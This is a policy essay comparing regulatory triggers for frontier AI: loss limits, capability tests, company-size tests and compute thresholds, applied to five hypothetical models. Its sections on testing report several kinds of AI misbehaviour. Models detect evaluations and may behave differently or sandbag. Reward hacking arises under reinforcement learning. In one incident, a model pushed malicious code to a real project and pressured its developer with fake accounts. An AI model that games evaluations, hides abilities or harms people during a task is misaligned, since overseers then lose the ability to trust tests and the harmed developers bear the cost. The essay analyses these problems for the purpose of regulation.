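Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He expects new transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, and at that rate the next model would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.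 At the 2022–2025 rate of 0.022 a year, reaching 0.70 would have taken almost a year and a half.

His main argument for loss is that nobody can write a test for an ability that nobody has thought of, but a fall in loss gives some warning that new abilities may be coming. This is also a fair criticism of triggers based on named abilities. Ordinary benchmarks also stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, which has not happened with loss.

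Comparing losses between companies' models is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 760. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58. This is easy to fix by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens and measuring every model on the same text. That text would have to stay out of everyone's training data, so someone trustworthy would have to keep it.

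Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes the same point with a longer comparison. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning.

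The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can easily make the loss look worse. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives, and using test text in a slightly unfamiliar format. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product. Customers pay for capability rather than a low pretraining loss, so a company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse model or lie.

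The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to seek high scores by unwanted means. He compared four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the models scored as follows.

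| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is weak evidence because it covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognized that it was being tested. Kaplan concedes that the result is preliminary. OpenAI also has a reason to worry about stronger base models, which can do more without writing out their reasoning and so leave less for a monitor to read. Kaplan answers that the monitors will improve too, which is plausible but hard to guarantee.

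According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods. They might then pass the limit by a wide margin as soon as it was lifted.

These objections are strongest against a hard limit. If falling below a certain loss only required a company to start testing, companies would have less reason to distort the measure, and a model with a low loss would almost certainly deserve testing. A high loss would not show that a model is safe, because heavy reinforcement learning could still make it dangerous. Anthropic's proposal uses loss in roughly this way, as an early warning. It would also track a capability index measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

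### Can a test establish a dangerous ability?

A legislature could drop these intermediate measures and base the trigger on the dangerous ability itself. It would then have to describe the ability precisely enough for two competent testers to agree on whether a model has it, and experience so far is discouraging. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, though it had not established that the model had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows a similar problem with AI research. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, contrary to the company's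 view.

A law therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. If duties begin only when someone demonstrates that a model has the ability, the law won't cover models whose ability is uncertain. If duties begin when the developer can't rule the ability out, most leading models may soon be covered, as they are under a compute threshold.

The test also has to predict real harm, and it does so much better in some fields than others. A test of hacking can closely resemble an attack, because the model either breaks into a realistic system or fails. In biology, most tests measure knowledge. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AISI's finding that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology is well beyond PhD level. This doesn't settle whether a novice with such a model could grow and spread a pathogen. A better test would compare the laboratory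 work of novices who have the model with that of novices who don't, but that takes months and has to use a harmless substitute for the pathogen.

A model may also fail a test only because the testers did not draw out its full abilities, a process known as elicitation. techUK reports that scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, remains a key factor in what AI systems can do. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that at the start of 2026, AI agents with little elicitation would score 54% on a standard test of software repair, and heavily optimised agents 87%. If a law set its threshold between those scores, whether a model crossed it would depend on how much effort the testers put into elicitation.

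Even published comparisons between companies can be affected by differences in elicitation. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in the configuration available to the public. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4, and that difference in configuration could explain some or all of the gap.

Inference compute makes it very expensive to show that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once. The chance of success on each attempt, p, then has to satisfy

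1 − (1 − p)^1000 ≤ 0.05,

so p can be at most about 0.005%. If the tester makes n attempts and all of them fail, this supports the claim only when

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05,

which requires about 58,000 failures. At $10 for each attempt, the average cost of a long run in AISI's cyber tests, this would cost about $580,000 for a single task. Testers can save money by dividing the task into steps and measuring each one, but then they have to assume that they know every route an attacker might take. A single success, on the other hand, proves that the model has the ability. So a capability test is good at confirming danger and much worse at certifying safety.

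### Models that suspect a test

A model's behaviour under test also has to resemble its behaviour elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

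How much this matters depends on what the test measures. An alignment evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, and a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. A capability test measures what the model can do, so suspicion distorts the result only if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The 96% figure measures suspicion and is not evidence of sandbagging, so it is a bigger problem for rules about a model's intentions than for rules about whether it can attack a computer network.

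However, a model that hides a bad intention might also hide an ability, and Anthropic's August risk report had to argue that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists as limitations that these capabilities are possibly stronger, and awareness of evaluations possibly more common, than the company believes. Testers can partly guard against sandbagging by fine-tuning a model on the task, which directly rewards good performance, but this requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service.

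An incident at AISI shows how hard test results can be to interpret. During a cyber test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its developer. Newer Claude models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or behaved better because they knew they were being evaluated. Both organisations had detailed records and still could not settle the question, so a court would probably find it no easier.

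### Who runs the test

A developer has a strong incentive for its model to test below a threshold, so someone else has to run the test or at least check it. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is among the best examples of outside checking, but it was limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither.

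Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a good argument for paying attention to capability, since limited capability was the most reliable reason for reassurance they could find. But that reassurance will disappear as the models improve, and regulators will then need much better evidence about behaviour.

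METR's access has since improved. For its November review of automated research, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to hosting outside evaluators who can test unreleased models. These arrangements still depend on the companies' consent, which a legal trigger could not rely on.

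There are also too few qualified testers. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, having tightened controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring. If a law had depended on AISI's cyber results, regulators would have gone weeks without them while models were advancing quickly in that field. Ziosi et al. (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, likewise say that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem so that officials can verify what companies tell them.

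### Testing before the model is finished

A company can test only a model that already exists, so test results come later than compute estimates. By then the company has paid for training and may be using the model internally, and someone may be trying to steal the weights. OpenAI had not yet released one of its models that broke into Hugging Face, so a trigger that applied only at release would have come too late.

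Developers can test a model during training. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a new round of tests after each fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run. This gives some warning, but a partly trained base model can't yet follow instructions or use tools well, so testers have to give it some quick post-training first. They may underestimate what months of reinforcement learning will add.

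Another reply is to forecast a model's abilities from smaller training runs. This method works very well for loss. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Particular abilities are harder to forecast. In one experiment, researchers used small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. The predictions came within 2 percentage points on four of the tests but were off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. Scores on ordinary multiple-choice tests like these should be easier to forecast than the ability to carry out a complex attack.

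Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods against past models. Some methods predict a test score directly from compute or the release date, while others first predict a measure of general ability and then convert it into a score. Their forecast of 87% for the best software agents at the start of 2026 was close to the best published result at the time, about 81%. But the forecast covers the whole field, and a regulator needs to know about one company's next model, which may depart from the trend. Anthropic's risk report lists sudden changes in capability with scale among its limitations.

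A waiting period may be more practical than a better forecast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that a company keep a newly trained model out of its own AI research for a few days while evaluators examine it, an idea Kaplan's post takes up. The test would still come after training, but before the model had much opportunity to do harm. The company would have to protect the weights in the meantime, and a few days would be too short for a laboratory trial in biology.

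None of these replies settles which developers have to test in the first place. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks, and update the definition regularly. Developers would then know what to test for. But Hugging Face alone hosts millions of models, most of them small variations on others, and that is too many to test thoroughly. A regulator has to narrow the field with a criterion that is easier to apply, such as training compute, the developer's revenue or the result of a quick screening test.

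## Developer size, moving lines and combined triggers, compared on the same cases

A company's revenue and research budget are easier to establish than the abilities of its models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, published the main argument for using such figures as triggers, an approach called entity-based regulation. Duties would begin when a company's annual spending on AI research or compute passes a set amount, and would often concern how the company works more than what any one model can do. Rules about particular models and uses would remain but matter less.

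### Duties based on the company

An annual budget covers everything that a per-model count tends to miss, including teacher models, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and failed experiments. A company that spends $1 billion a year on compute would get about 6 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and the speed DeepSeek's chips averaged. It could divide this among twelve models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP each and keep all of them under California's threshold, but a spending test would still apply to the company.

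Existing laws and proposals already use several tests of this kind, usually alongside another condition.

| Law or proposal | Size of the company | Other condition |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, heavier duties | More than $500 million in gross revenue, including affiliates | A model above 10^26 operations |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (bill) | More than $100 million in compute for models over 12 months | More than $5 million in compute for the model |
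| California ballot initiative (proposed) | Measures such as a $10 billion valuation, $500 million in AI research spending or 500 AI staff | A capability threshold set by a new commission |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion in AI research spending | Models above 10^25 FLOP |

The Michigan figures come from CSIS, and the initiative's figures come from its text, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*. The initiative treats training compute above 10^26 as another measure of a company's scale.

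A laboratory may spend billions before it sells anything, and under SB 53 it would have only the lighter duties until its revenue reached the threshold. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover such a laboratory. Anthropic also counts only revenue from AI, so if a supermarket chain trained one large model, its grocery sales wouldn't make it qualify. But gross revenue appears in a company's audited accounts, whereas working out AI revenue takes judgement, because nobody can say exactly how much of, for example, a search engine's advertising income comes from AI.

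Revenue cutoffs have tended to rise. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, from 2025, suggested a possible cutoff of about $100 million in annual revenue. SB 53 also started at $100 million, according to the California State Assembly, before legislators raised it to $500 million.

The obvious objection to a size test is that a developer's finances don't show how dangerous its models are. A small company can release a dangerous model, and once the weights are public, the company's finances don't affect what other people do with them.

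### A threshold relative to the largest training run

A fixed threshold covers more companies every year as compute gets cheaper, which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls "scope creep". Kumar and Manning, whose forecasts for fixed thresholds run to hundreds of models, also looked at a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a steady number that a small agency could handle.

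California's statute already requires the California Department of Technology to recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier" and to developers who are at the frontier. That wording could justify raising the threshold as training runs grow, but it could equally justify lowering it, because McCandlish has disclosed that some frontier Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

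A relative threshold has a serious defect if the aim is to find dangerous models. If the trends behind the 11-fold yearly growth in effective compute continue, the threshold will rise fourfold a year while the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2.8. An ability that takes exactly the threshold amount of compute today would, in two years, take about 1/130 of the threshold at that time. The ability itself would be no less harmful, although society may have had time to prepare for it.

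Developers would also need to know the size of their competitors' largest runs, which companies keep secret. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is exempt if the largest run is 10^27, which puts the threshold at 10^26, but covered if the largest run is 3 × 10^26, which puts it at 3 × 10^25. An agency could remove this uncertainty by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing one threshold each January, though one company could still raise the threshold for everybody by training a huge and wasteful model.

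### A lower threshold for biology

Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA and proteins. A separate threshold makes sense because these models are small compared with chatbots, but one that designs proteins or genomes could help with a pathogen even if it cannot hold a conversation.

Leading biological models passed that threshold quickly. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, from 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, from 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and similar sequences, which works out to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both are below the general European threshold, so a rule using only that threshold would not have covered them.

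But compute is an even worse measure of danger here than it is for chatbots, because the danger depends so much on which sequences the developer includes in the training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants. The same model trained with those viruses included would need almost the same compute and could be much more worrying.

If "primarily" means more than half of the training, a developer who has used 10^24 FLOP on biological data could avoid the threshold by adding slightly more than 10^24 FLOP of training on ordinary text. At the prices above, this would cost about $1.6 million. A threshold that counted only the training on biological data would be harder to avoid, but officials would have to inspect the training data to enforce it. The approach also does not extend to hacking, because nearly every general model trains on large amounts of code.

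### A low threshold followed by tests

LawAI, a legal think tank, told California's working group on frontier models that compute thresholds are an excellent initial filter and that capability evaluations are a particularly promising complement. It also recommended tiers, exemptions and multiple definitions. In such a combined system, regulators use compute only to determine who has to take the next step. The threshold can be low because crossing it leads to little more than a cheap test.

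Suppose the compute threshold for screening is 10^24 FLOP. Training a model of that size costs about $1.6 million if the chips run at the speed DeepSeek achieved and cost $2 an hour each. A screening test of 1,000 attempts at one hacking task, at $10 per attempt, would add $10,000, or 0.6%. The full test of 58,000 attempts would add $580,000, more than a third of the training cost. Requiring the full test from every developer would be hard on small ones, so the screen is meant to limit it to a few.

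A screen that counts only complete successes would be nearly useless, though. If a model fails 1,000 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The screen would have to measure partial progress, for instance by recording how many steps of an attack the model completes, and send any model that makes some progress to full testing.

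The EU uses a rebuttable presumption instead of a screen. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, which suits a company with an obviously weak model better than one with a borderline case. CSIS suggests that Michigan's legislators consider replacing the low floor on cost in their bill with a power to designate individual models, like the EU's.

The proposed California initiative combines developer size with capability. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), it would create a commission to define the capability threshold and regulate sufficiently large companies above it. The Governor of California's November recommendations go further, calling for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. As written, they need no trigger, but a two-person company cannot pay for that much testing, so the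 Legislature would presumably have to reintroduce a trigger by creating tiers.

### The dispute over 10^25

The most contested combined trigger comes from a developer, Anthropic (2026), which proposed it in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Federal duties would apply to companies that develop models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least annually. Covered companies would, among other duties, publish a risk report every six months and engage an independent evaluator. Anthropic added that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

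In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. Safety advocates thought it was too weak, while David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, thought it reached too far. In a post on 17 October, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

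He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. The rules would therefore reach developers of less capable systems, and established companies could absorb the costs more easily than smaller rivals.

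Sacks is right that small companies can reach 10^25 FLOP. At the prices used above, it costs about $16 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. He is less convincing when he judges how close a model is to the frontier by comparing its training compute with that of the largest run. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP uses a twentieth of the compute of a 10^27 run, yet Anthropic says some of its own models below 10^26 advanced the state of the art.

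The objection about cost mostly fails against the framework as published, because of the second condition. A start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and a $200 million research budget has no duties under the framework, however much compute it uses for a model. SB 53 would already require the same start-up to publish reports and disclose incidents if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. If a federal law with Anthropic's two conditions replaced the state laws, small developers would have fewer duties than they have now.

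Sacks was attacking the bill, however, which may differ from the framework behind it. Cimino's description suggests, but doesn't prove, that the bill kept the size condition. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, concentrates on other faults, such as evaluators who certify themselves.

Sacks's argument is stronger where he says "eventually", because the framework adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation but not for the industry's growth. A company whose $50 million in AI revenue doubles every year would pass the threshold in a little over three years. Regulating a company of that size isn't obviously unfair, but an annual cost of $10 million would be 2% of its revenue, compared with 0.2% for a competitor ten times as large.

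The framework also leaves open who counts as the developer of a modified model. Many successful software companies fine-tune open-weight models that someone else trained. If the original training counts towards the 10^25 threshold, as it does under SB 53, a company with a popular product could be covered after a week of fine-tuning, and the framework could bring in a good part of Silicon Valley. A rule like the European Commission's, which makes a modifier responsible only after it has used a third of the original compute, would prevent this but would also exempt most distillation.

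So Anthropic's size condition is a fairly good answer to Sacks, but it exempts small developers' dangerous models along with their harmless ones. Federal preemption would make such gaps worse. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on LessWrong, describes another federal draft that would impose transparency duties only on companies with roughly 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. For three years, it would also stop states from enforcing laws about the development of any AI model, including models the federal duties don't cover. Anthropic's framework opposes preemption unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its own proposals.

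### Five cases

To compare the triggers on concrete models, we assume that the first four models below have a hacking ability that a careful test would find, and that the fifth does not.

1. **Sparse open model.** It took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, like DeepSeek-V3, and its developer used no teacher. The company has $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $300 million, half of which goes on compute for its models.
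2. **Distilled student.** It has 8 billion parameters and took 7 × 10^23 FLOP, including the base model. A start-up trained it on answers from a commercial teacher that had taken 5 × 10^25.
3. **Internal teacher.** It took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A company with billions in AI revenue uses it only to train other models.
4. **Efficient frontier model.** It took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a similarly rich company sells access to it.
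5. **Large weak model.** It took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, much of it wasted on poor data. The company earns $100 million and spends $600 million on research.

An ideal trigger would cover the first four and leave out the fifth.

| Trigger | Sparse open model | Distilled student | Internal teacher | Efficient frontier model | Large weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26, as in California | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, lighter duties |
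| 10^25 with rebuttal and designation, as in the EU | Only if designated | Only if designated | Unclear | Yes | Yes, unless rebutted |
| 10^25, counting the teacher's training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tenth of the largest run (10^27) | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10^23 for biological data | No | No | No | No | No |
| Size alone, with Anthropic's dollar figures | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
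| Michigan's two spending tests | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's size and 10^25 conditions | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability test at release | Yes | Yes, if anyone tests it | No | Yes | No |
| 10^24, then tests before any use | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Tested, then let go |

No single trigger classifies all five cases correctly. The biological threshold covers none of them because it is meant for a different purpose, and it would work only as an addition to another rule.

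Michigan's bill is the only spending rule that covers the sparse model, which cost about $5.6 million to train at DeepSeek's published prices, just over the bill's $5 million floor. If the price of a chip-hour fell by 11%, the bill would no longer cover the same model, even though its abilities hadn't changed. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed dollar floor corresponds to more FLOP, so the bill becomes worse at catching efficient models.

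Counting the teacher's training compute raises the student's total from 7 × 10^23 to about 5 × 10^25, which is enough to cover the student. It still misses the sparse model, which reached a similar ability by another method. CSIS criticized New York's distillation clause for the same reason, since other techniques can also produce small, powerful models. The wider count would also cover a harmless student of the same teacher, and it depends on the start-up disclosing where it got its training data.

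The internal teacher reverses the usual ranking of the European and American rules. California has the higher threshold, but its law applies once a company trains a model, and the California Department of Technology directs companies on its page to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In Europe, coverage depends largely on whether using a teacher to make a commercial student counts as placing the teacher on the market. A capability test at release misses the teacher, although it is the most capable of the five models.

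Anthropic's proposal gives the same results as company size alone in these cases, so the 10^25 condition adds nothing. That condition matters for a rich company that builds only small models. If Alibaba or Amazon had trained the sparse model, a company-size test would cover it, but Anthropic's combined trigger would not unless the company also had a model above 10^25. The compute condition mainly determines which companies are covered, because a covered company's six-monthly risk report would have to discuss every model it serves to customers, including those below the threshold, as well as any much riskier model it uses internally.

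The relative threshold matches California's today only because a tenth of the largest run, 10^27, happens to be 10^26. If the largest run grows fourfold, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26, and a new teacher or weak model of the same size as before would not be covered. The law would also have to specify whether a model covered when it was trained stays covered after the threshold rises.

A threshold of 10^24 followed by tests misses the student, which took slightly less compute to train. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^23 would cover the student, but also a great many more models, each of which might cost only $800,000 to train. A narrower fix is to require a screening test for any student whose teacher has already shown a dangerous ability, whatever the student's compute. A company could avoid the test by hiding its teacher, but the rule would cover the openly distilled models that leading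 developers routinely produce.

### Advance notice, simplicity and outside checks

California's statute directs the Department of Technology to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, so Congress could settle much of the question by adopting one. LawAI adds that a good definition should track risk and resist circumvention. The five cases deal with risk, and the table below covers the other criteria.

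| Trigger | Can a developer know before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Yes | Partly, through chip suppliers | Train more efficiently |
| Counting the teacher's training | Only with figures for the teacher | No | Hardly | Conceal the teacher |
| Relative compute threshold | Only if officials publish it | Yes, once published | Only with every large developer's figures | Train after a rival's larger run |
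| Biological threshold | Yes | Fairly | Only with access to the data | Add ordinary text |
| Company size | Usually | Yes for gross revenue, less so for AI revenue | Yes, from audited accounts | Put the model in a separate company |
| Capability test | No | No | Only with access to the model | Test without much effort |
| Low compute threshold, then tests | Yes for the duty to test | Two steps | Partly | Stay below the low threshold |

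Gross revenue does nearly as well as a fixed compute threshold on advance notice, equally well on simplicity and better on outside checks. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company knows every January whether it is over the revenue threshold, and an auditor can confirm the figure without AI expertise. SB 53 also counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't get under the threshold by splitting into affiliates. The definition of a covered developer in Anthropic's framework has no such provision, and a bill based on the framework would need to add one.

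A two-step trigger scores badly on simplicity if the whole process counts, but most developers would deal only with the first step. A company training a model with 10^23 FLOP could tell from its compute alone that it didn't need to do anything. One training with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would know to budget for a screen, though it wouldn't know the result in advance. SB 53 already has two steps, compute and then revenue, and companies have managed to apply it.
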